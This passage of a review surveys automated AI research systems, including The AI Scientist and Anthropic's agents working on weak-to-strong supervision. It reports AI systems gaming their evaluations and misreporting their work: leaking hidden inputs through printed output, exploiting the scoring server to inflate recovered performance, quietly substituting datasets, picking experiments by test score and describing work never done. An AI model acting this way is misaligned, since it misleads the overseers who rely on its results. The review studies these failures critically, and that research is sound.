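| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | all of train.py | 0.9770 | 5% |
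| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

The agent that could change only the settings took tiny steps and did worse than random search. Letting the agent edit the code helped considerably. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Claude Opus 4.6 falls short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002 and each method's results varied about ten times as much between seeds, so three seeds are too few to tell which is better. The agents also had no tools and returned each new file in a single reply, so an agent that can look things up and debug its code might do better. On the other hand, the 24 hours didn't include the time the language models took to reply.

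Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model, achieved the best result. CMA-ES proposes settings for every experiment, and in 30% of them the language model receives the proposal and can override it. In one case the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. When Qwen3.5-27B replaced Claude and controlled 80% of the experiments, the result worsened to 0.9902. These results fit the finding in the previous section that conventional tuning can produce much of the later improvement in an evolutionary run.

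### One lineage instead of a population

Autoresearch does not need a measure of diversity or a way to choose parents, and its history is a readable list of accepted edits. But its keep-or-revert rule discards promising changes that first make the score worse.

Suppose the current program scores 0.990, where lower is better. A deeper network scores 0.994 because the learning rate is now too high for it, and a lower learning rate on the old network scores 0.992. The two changes together would score 0.984, but if the agent tries them one at a time, it reverts both. A MAP-Elites grid with network depth as a feature could keep the deeper network in its own cell until a later edit lowered the learning rate.

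A language model is less likely to get stuck here than random mutation, because it may have learned that deeper networks often need lower learning rates and can then make both changes at once. It can also read in the record that the deeper network failed and try the idea again. Neither ability helps if nobody yet knows which second change is needed. Karpathy described the single path as a first step, to be followed by many agents exploring in parallel.

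### How repeated choices overfit

Every decision to keep or revert an edit uses the same validation text, and some edits suit that text by chance. In the table below, the real effect is what an edit would do on unlimited new text, and the chance effect is specific to the validation text. The units are thousandths of a bit per byte, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Edit | Real effect | Chance effect | Measured change | Decision |
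|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 | −1 | keep |
| B | +1 | −3 | −2 | keep |
| C | 0 | +3 | +3 | revert |
| D | +2 | −3 | −1 | keep |
| E | −1 | +2 | +1 | revert |

If the effects are additive, the three accepted edits improve the validation result from 0.990 to 0.986 but worsen the result on new text from 0.990 to 0.991. The chance effects of all five edits add up to zero, but the rule tends to keep edits helped by chance, and it rejects E, a real improvement. Repeating each run with another seed would average out the randomness of training, but measuring how well an edit works on text in general requires new text. Karpathy's larger model provides a partial check, since a change that helped the small model by luck is unlikely to speed up another one.

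Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, measured this kind of overfitting in a loop that wrote programs to find patterns in DNA. As one run's score on its 15 search cases climbed, its score on 53 held-out cases rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. The problem also occurred without the loop. Among 114 programs that the same model wrote independently, the one with the best search score did badly on the held-out cases.

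### The Little Scientist's test of explicit hypotheses

Autoresearch doesn't require its agent to explain why an edit should work. Smith, an independent researcher, built The Little Scientist to find out whether following the scientific method would help. In each iteration, the agent writes down a hypothesis, predicts a range for the score, changes the code, tests it and then explains any difference between the prediction and the result. If progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way of looking at the problem.

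The DNA patterns are short sequences that particular proteins bind to. The score is the probability that a program ranks a real binding region above a decoy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Little Scientist produced a program that ran 11 times as fast as STREME, a standard tool, and averaged 0.842 across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME.

Smith then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Smith ran each of ten versions ten times and compared their scores after 15 iterations with the expected best score of 15 independent programs from the same model, about 0.846. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat that. The full method averaged about 0.80, although it used 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for the 15 independent programs. The best version, at about 0.89, was given only the problem, the evaluation interface, a starting program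 and its last attempt.

The agents were also poor at predicting their results. Depending on the version, the actual score fell within the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the agents did not get better at predicting during a run.

On the held-out cases, the differences nearly disappeared. The best program from the full method scored 0.877, the best independent program 0.876 and the best from the minimal loop 0.874. Smith concludes that such agents recombine knowledge already in the model and do not reach new knowledge by reasoning, which is a broad claim to base on one task and one model, GLM-4.7. Smith had registered the prediction that removing parts would not help, so the advantage of simpler versions is an exploratory finding. This finding is evidence against written hypotheses and predictions in this setting, but not against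 inheritance, because the minimal loop still built on its last attempt.

### AVO: testing and repair inside each step

In AlphaEvolve, fixed code chooses the parent, the model replies once and the evaluator scores the result. In NVIDIA's AVO (agentic variation operators), one coding agent does all of this. The agent reads earlier versions and hardware manuals, then can edit, compile, test and measure any number of times before committing a new version. A version joins the lineage only if its output is correct and it matches or beats the best score so far.

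Attempts between commits can be slow or even broken, so the agent can try a change that worsens the code at first, as long as it finds a second change that compensates for it before committing.

In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the system for seven days on attention kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chips, using Claude Opus 4.6. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and committed 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, though in some configurations the difference was within measurement noise. Across 80 combinations of input size and type, most of them not used in the search, the kernel averaged 10% faster than cuDNN and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4. The paper does not report the cost in dollars.

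The largest single gain came from removing a check. The kernel keeps a running total that it sometimes has to rescale. Version 19 checked at every step whether rescaling was needed, which made groups of threads wait for one another. Version 20 always multiplies the total, using 1 when no rescaling is needed, which also allowed the agent to use a faster way of keeping memory operations in order. Together, these changes made one type of attention 8.1% faster.

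A supervising mechanism steps in when the agent stalls or repeats unsuccessful edits. Removing it hurt performance more than removing the manuals did. In 24-hour runs on another kernel, the full system reached 18.4 microseconds, compared with 18.8 without the manuals and 34.6 without the supervisor.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a single lineage misses improvements. They ran eight separate lineages for 32 hours, and eight that shared their kernels every four hours. On three tasks, the best kernel from the sharing group took 4% to 13% less time than the best from the separate group. They call this result preliminary, but both groups had the same budget, so it is some evidence that a population helps even when the agents are capable.

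### AgentDiscover: an agent that plans its own search

Farahbakhsh and colleagues at Texas A&M University introduced AgentDiscover in October 2026. It lets the agent decide how to use a large archive, a database that stores every candidate with its score, parents and ideas, along with lessons from earlier sessions. The agent can retrieve the best candidate for each idea, a selection similar to MAP-Elites, or write any other query. It can also build tools and run experiments before submitting a candidate.

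A server scores each submission outside the agent's workspace and returns the result and the remaining distance to a target. As a session goes on, the agent rereads more text at every step and becomes less likely to depart from its earlier reasoning. When it stalls or continuing becomes too expensive, it writes a lesson and stops. A fresh agent then starts with the same database and tools. Another agent can read the session logs and write advice on how to search.

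In one test, every system used Claude Opus 5 to speed up a program on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover reduced the program to 1,016 cycles for $25 and 960 for $100. The best rival, EvoX, reached 1,098 after $118. On seven past AtCoder contests, with budgets of $100 to $200 each, AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first among the original competitors.

Each of these results comes from a single run, and the dollar figures are estimates from list prices. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not yet analysed which search strategies the agents chose, so the gain may come more from the experiments and fresh starts than from the freedom to choose parents. In a smaller test with five runs per setting, four agents sharing the database found good programs sooner than one agent did, but at no lower cost.

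The archive can also pass on answers that candidates obtained by cheating. In one task, candidates had to distribute work across processors without seeing the next workload. They printed their hidden inputs, the server returned the printed text as feedback, and later candidates contained the answers. This raised the score to 0.201, from a best of 0.153 without cheating. The server now withholds printed output.

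### TTT-Discover: inheritance in the model's weights

In all of these systems, the language model stays the same and only its input text changes. TTT-Discover also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). In each of a run's 50 steps, the system picks eight starting solutions from its archive, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve each one. The evaluator scores all 512 attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of added weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

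To choose starting solutions, the system gives each earlier solution the value

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √(1 + *T*)/(1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the best score among its direct offspring, *P* is higher for solutions that rank well, *T* is the total number of expansions so far and *n* counts those that began from this solution or its descendants. The constant *c* sets the weight of the second term, which favors solutions that the system has rarely tried.

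Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by computing *e*^(β*R*) from its score *R*, dividing by the group's average of *e*^(β*R*), and subtracting 1. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average score would give them weights of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, TTT-Discover's formula gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training discourages even the middle attempt and strongly favors the best. The system adjusts β during training.

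A TTT-Discover run costs about $500. On the overlap problem from the previous section, it lowered the bound to 0.380876, below AlphaEvolve's. Its version of a kernel used in predicting protein structures ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, less than half the best human entry's 4,531. It set no record on a second kernel task or on one of the inequalities.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two forms of inheritance separately on the first kernel, using a different type of chip. The best human time was 1,371 microseconds.

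| | Always starting from scratch | Starting from earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training the weights did almost nothing without earlier solutions to build on, but combining training with reuse of earlier solutions beat the best human. These are single runs, but the differences are large.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that, on coding tasks with frequent, informative scores, results were best after one or two training steps and got worse with more. Its runs had 320 attempts, compared with 25,600 in TTT-Discover, and used a simpler training method, so the type of task may not be the only reason more training didn't help.

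Written notes may also work as well as weight training while using less computation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept the search procedures of TTT-Discover and a similar system but replaced weight training with two sets of notes. One set contains practical lessons from failures and successes, and the other contains ideas that improved a score. The model that writes the programs also maintains the notes. On five mathematical tasks, this gave better results with 83% to 85% less computation. The margins were often small, such as 0.380862 against 0.380876 on the overlap problem, and the scores for weight training came from the original papers. Liu and colleagues did not test the kernel task, where weight training had made the largest difference.

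AgentDiscover, which also keeps its model's weights fixed, beat TTT-Discover's published results on all eight measures they shared, at $10 or $100 per task. It used much stronger models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the comparison is better evidence of what a user can now buy than of whether to train the weights.

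## The AI Scientist: from idea to reviewed paper

The AI Scientist takes a topic in machine learning and produces a complete research paper on it, with experiments, figures and references. The loops in the previous sections optimize a score that a program can compute. There is no such score for whether a paper is sound, so The AI Scientist relies on language models to judge most of its own work.

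Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist with university researchers in Canada and Britain. Their paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in March 2026 and describes two versions. The 2024 version extends a code template written by a person. The 2025 version, summarized in the table, writes its own code from the start.

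| Stage | What the system generates | What judges it | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | a research proposal | the model's own reflection and a literature search | the proposal |
| Experiments | scripts, results and plots | the Python interpreter, a model that reads images, and a model that compares results | the best script, its results and notes |
| Manuscript | a paper | a format checker and the image-reading model | the finished PDF |
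| Review | five reviews | one more model call, in the role of a senior reviewer | a score and a verdict |

The AI Scientist passes code and notes from one experiment to the next, but only within a single paper. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, the project's principal investigator, hopes for communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on the system's earlier ones, but says this needs additional research.

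### Ideas and the literature search

In the 2024 version, the user supplies a template, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on the ideas already in its archive. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble published work.

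The 2025 version starts with a proposal that reads like a paper's abstract and isn't tied to any existing code. It searches the literature while it develops the proposal, so what it finds can change the idea.

The novelty check in the 2024 version was weak. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave the system a template for a simple movie recommender and asked for ways to save energy. It labelled all ten of its ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known technique. It also labelled as novel two example ideas the researchers had supplied, although one came from published papers that use the same name for it. Beel and colleagues attribute these errors to a search that matches keywords without assessing how a new idea relates to older ones.

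### Experiments in a line and in a tree

The 2024 version plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template for each one. If the code crashes, Aider receives the error message and tries up to four times to fix the code. After each experiment, the system writes notes in a journal, which it consults before the next one.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025) found that this procedure often led to short-sighted research because each step built directly on the one before. They replaced it with a tree search in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. Each node of the tree is one attempt, with its plan, script, results and plots. The search allows up to 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, and each node can run for up to an hour.

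The system marks a node as buggy if its script crashes or if the image-reading model finds a problem in its plots, such as a missing legend. It then picks several nodes to develop further. Some are buggy nodes to repair, and the rest are those a language model judges most promising from their scores, training curves and plots.

When a stage ends, a language model picks the best node, and that node's script becomes the root of the next stage's tree. The system also repeats the node's experiment with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary. If the main experiments finish much faster than their time limit, the system suggests harder ones.

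One run explored how to stop a network from relying on shortcuts, such as recognizing a digit by its color instead of its shape. In the first node, the system built a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors. In later nodes, it fixed a crash, balanced the colors across the training and test data, and added photographs of faces and birds. The ablations varied parts of the method, such as the length of its warm-up period.

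A crash clearly shows that a script has failed, but a script that runs and produces plots counts as working even if it tests the wrong thing. Only a language model's judgment can then keep its results out of the paper.

### Writing and reviewing the manuscript

In the 2024 version, Aider fills in an empty conference template section by section, using the journal and the plots. It searches up to 20 times for papers to cite and writes a reason for including each one. In the 2025 version, a reasoning model writes the whole paper in one pass and then revises it. The image-reading model checks that captions match their figures.

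The last component, the Automated Reviewer, reads the PDF and writes five separate reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Another model call combines them into a score out of 10 and a decision to accept or reject. The reviewer doesn't run the code or read the experiment logs.

### Three papers at a workshop

To see how human reviewers would judge the results, the developers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about ideas that unexpectedly failed. It received 43 submissions in total. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review potentially AI-generated papers. The developers had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that the workshop accepted.

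Yamada and colleagues chose which papers to submit, but nobody edited them. The system generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's description, then about 20 more after the researchers changed the prompt to ask for practical applications. The researchers picked three of these ideas, ran the whole pipeline several times on each and submitted the best manuscript from each. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review.

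The researchers wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and they don't say how many manuscripts they discarded. As with the best-of-*k* scores described earlier, a good result after selection does not show how well a typical run performs.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the developers judged in their own review that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

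The successful paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system's hypothesis was that a network would do this better if training penalized large changes between its representations of successive symbols. The penalty brought no significant improvement on artificial arithmetic expressions and sometimes made learning worse. This negative result suited the workshop's theme.

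### Errors that the reviewers did not catch

The developers examined the paper's code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A network can answer those questions from memory, so the test poorly measures how well it handles new combinations, and the negative result is weak evidence about the penalty.

The paper's wording was also misleading. The code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols. Yamada and colleagues warn that readers could think the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty that way and recommended acceptance partly for an interesting idea that the experiment had not tested.

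Yamada and colleagues published one other review, which gave a score of 6. The reviewer chose a confidence rating of 2, meaning they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Neither review mentions the overlap, which would be hard to notice without the code.

The developers also found a caption that misdescribed its graph and a figure that contradicted the text. The system's plan had included tests on machine translation, but the paper used only artificial arithmetic. Even so, the developers considered the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for a workshop.

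### How the Automated Reviewer compares with people

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's. Their human baseline came from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. The table uses ICLR papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the decisions.

| | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer |
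|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that it also accepts | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers that it also rejects | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the two) | 66% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer and the human committee have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

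Suppose a conference accepts 32 of 100 submissions, the same proportion as ICLR 2025. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62, including 35 that the conference rejected. A second human committee would accept about 27, including 12 that the conference rejected. The Automated Reviewer is good at recognizing papers that people like but poor at filtering out weak ones.

Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than the human committee, 0.67 to 0.49. But F1 does not count correct rejections, so it favors a lenient reviewer. The two scores also come from different conferences, so the comparison is inexact, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

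An earlier version of the reviewer was too strict instead. Beel and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on ten papers, five that human reviewers had accepted and five that they had rejected. It accepted only one, which the human reviewers had rejected. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that the reviewer's standards depend heavily on the model and setup.

### Better models and more computation

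Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with language models released from 2023 to 2025. Newer models produced higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Papers from the best recent models scored close to the borderline for workshop papers. Sakana AI calls this trend a scaling law and expects much more capable versions of The AI Scientist as language models improve.

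Papers also scored modestly higher when the tree search could run more experiments. Across four experiment budgets, with 30 papers at each, average scores stayed between about 3 and 4 out of 10.

These scores don't show how much of the improvement was in the research itself. Newer models write better prose as well as better code, and the Automated Reviewer receives only the finished paper. It was also validated on papers written by people. A person who writes a clear, well-organized paper has often done careful experiments too, but this link is probably weaker when a language model writes the paper.

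### Invented numbers and selective results

Beel and colleagues examined the experiments behind the 2024 version's manuscripts. Five of the 12 failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

One experiment tested a way to save computation by choosing how many times to split the data when evaluating a model. The system was supposed to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 splits, but it used 2 every time. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, which made the new method look better than it was.

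The system's reviewer rejected all seven papers, but it overlooked the faulty experiments and missing sections, and often cited less important problems, such as the use of a single small dataset. Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment. The papers cost about $6 each in model calls and took about 3.5 hours of human work, so a careless user could produce many of them.

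The 2025 version has subtler problems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested it alongside Agent Laboratory, a similar open system. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, where the system must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes.

To detect cheating, researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported scores above 97%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, but had not looked at the test answers. The papers did not always disclose the substitution.

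In another experiment, Luo and colleagues examined how the system chooses which results to develop or report. They gave it sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. It chose the best one 82% of the time and never chose the worst. They then reversed the test scores but left the others unchanged. The system now chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, because its test score was the highest.

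Choosing experiments by their test scores favors results that were high by chance, just as the keep-or-revert rule in autoresearch favors lucky edits.

Luo and colleagues also gave the system 20 datasets and asked it to choose some for its experiments. When the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without those scores. The researchers found no evidence that it deliberately chose flattering metrics. But in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setup, it reported other metrics, such as training loss, instead of the two it had been given.

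### Checking the code and logs

A reader who has only the paper can rarely detect these problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether papers had particular flaws, and half of the papers did. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Given the code and logs as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy improved most for leaks of test data into training, rising from 46% to 80%.

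The researchers had planted some of the flaws, and the judge still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers. Even so, the experiment supports their recommendation that journals and conferences require code and full logs for AI-generated research. Beel and colleagues also call for complete logs, including those of abandoned experiments.

The Automated Reviewer has none of this material. A better model in the same role might detect more contradictions in the text, but it could not detect an undisclosed change of dataset if the paper was internally consistent.

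### The developers' answer

The 2025 version fixes some of the problems that Beel and colleagues found. It needs no template, repeats experiments to measure variation, and checks its figures for duplicates and unclear labels. Yamada and colleagues cite the evaluation in passing but don't answer its criticisms, and the main *Nature* article cites neither of the two evaluations.

In the article, Lu and colleagues concede many of the same weaknesses, listing naive ideas, incorrect implementations, a lack of rigor and inaccurate citations among the common failures. They argue that machine-learning systems often improve quickly once they begin to work, and they expect longer autonomous tasks to become feasible. But they warn that models may continue to be confidently wrong, which would prevent people from relying on AI-generated papers.

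The developers released the system's code and the data from the workshop experiment, which partly meets the demand for transparency. They also watermark the papers the system generates. Better disclosure would help outsiders find mistakes, but it would not stop the system from choosing experiments by their test scores.

### What newer models can do

The models in the *Nature* paper date from 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has since tested newer ones on its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October.

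*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, including the two in its title. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a pipeline where models choose what to keep. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, so the scores don't depend on a model's judgment. But the tasks all come from one organization, and many are not scientific experiments.

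A Carnegie Mellon test was closer to The AI Scientist's job. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported in November 2026 that nine models had each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Specialists from US national laboratories had set the problems. The models had internet access, powerful computers and no time limit.

None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the specialists' requirements, and about 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because the models described work they had not done. Some papers gave numbers that contradicted the models' own logs, and 21 narrowed the problem without saying so. More time did not bring better results. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra, which did best, took a median of 1.3 hours.

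GPT-6 Astra produced 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check, but it also did the judging. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. If it has the bias toward its own work that Epoch observed, its lead may be smaller than it appears.

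## Claude agents doing alignment research at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model worked on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Results on this problem can be scored numerically, unlike the AI Scientist's papers, which need a judge. Most alignment problems have no such score, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges.

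The problem is weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model, in place of a human, label the training data for a stronger model. The strong model might copy the weak model's mistakes, or it might learn the intended task and outperform the weak model.

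### Performance gap recovered

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the usual measure of success in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lays out the three training runs it requires. Researchers train the weak model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the weak baseline. They then train the strong model on labels that the weak model produces. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

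(method − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the strong model's ceiling is 80%, and a new training method brings the strong model to 75%. The method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

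### Nine agents and a shared forum

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a strong model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a weak one with 0.5 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, with code for training models and for several published methods. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. An agent could send its predictions any number of times to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

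The agents also had a forum for their findings and a store for copies of their code, so later attempts could draw on earlier ones. Unlike the model in AlphaEvolve, which receives a parent program, each agent read what the others had tried, including what failed, downloaded their code if it looked useful, and decided for itself what to build on. During development, sharing worked best when the system copied all findings into every workspace. When agents had to query a database instead, they searched by keyword and missed findings they didn't know to look for.

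Wen and colleagues think using agents this way is more promising than evolutionary search, which selects ideas only by their scores. If a good idea scores badly because training became unstable, an evolutionary search might abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training log, correct the settings and try again. They base this view on their experience during development, not on a controlled comparison.

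Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weight of each training example. To measure the effect, they sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the ideas are spread. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on one family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one.

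Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families of methods, such as training the strong model on its own predictions, and the entropy fell. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR, though it was still almost three times the human result. Agents also did worse with more detailed guidance, whether they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps or choose from a prewritten list of specific ideas.

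### People reached 0.23 and the agents 0.97

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents' 0.97 is also the highest of many scores on the same test data. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, so its scores can't show how much of the gain came from repeated selection.

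One of the unusual methods, which the researchers describe as alien, checks whether the weak model's label for each example fits how the strong model represents the data. For instance, examples that the strong model represents similarly should have the same label. The method then trains on the half of the data that fits best, and it reached a PGR of 0.75.

### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

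The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to two other tasks, judging whether math answers are correct and judging whether programs are correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The top method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse than its teacher on code. This method relies on the guesses the strong model makes before training, which are much less accurate for code.

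A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system improved performance by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

The method in the trial estimates the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct, partly from how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to the other. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of measuring the preferences was too simple. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop those ideas.

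### Shortcuts that bypassed the teacher

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without learning anything from the weak model. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it every time. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others kept whichever random seeds happened to score well, or inferred some hidden labels from changes in their score.

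None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions stopped the exploits only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Under more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks.

Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the affected entries. The team had also run the main search on the chat task because it was the hardest to exploit, and used math and code only to test transfer. Testing a math method on harder math problems would not have exposed the shortcuts, because they worked on those problems too. A method developed on chat data can't depend on a quirk of math problems, so the 0.94 on math is better evidence of a real advance than the 0.97 on chat.

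*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) illustrates how misleading a score that agents can see may become. Its Claude-based research agents had access to validation data and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar system to faults that public benchmarks already measure. For each of ten faults, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the fault out of a small open model.

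Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each researcher agent then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. Every attempt began in a fresh session, so the agents passed on what they had learned through the forum, a leaderboard and each agent's memory file. A search lasted up to 48 hours.

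The score resembles PGR, with the original model as the baseline and a perfect benchmark result as the ceiling. Each fault had three to five scores, which the evaluator combined with a geometric mean. This favors methods that improve every benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. The geometric mean would be zero if the third benchmark had not improved at all.

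The table gives the best result for each fault, as reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers later dropped "reliably" from the title.

| Fault | What the model does | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | pursues a proxy for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | says something it privately knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
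| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
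| Hallucination | makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's belief instead of the truth | 26% |

For every fault, the model trained with the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They had used that benchmark to select the methods, so Petri is a more independent test. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behavior in another. The trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every Petri test.

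But a higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a safer model. Petri's judge scores behavior from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. For deception, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two faults and leave open whether the benefit of ranking higher really levels off.

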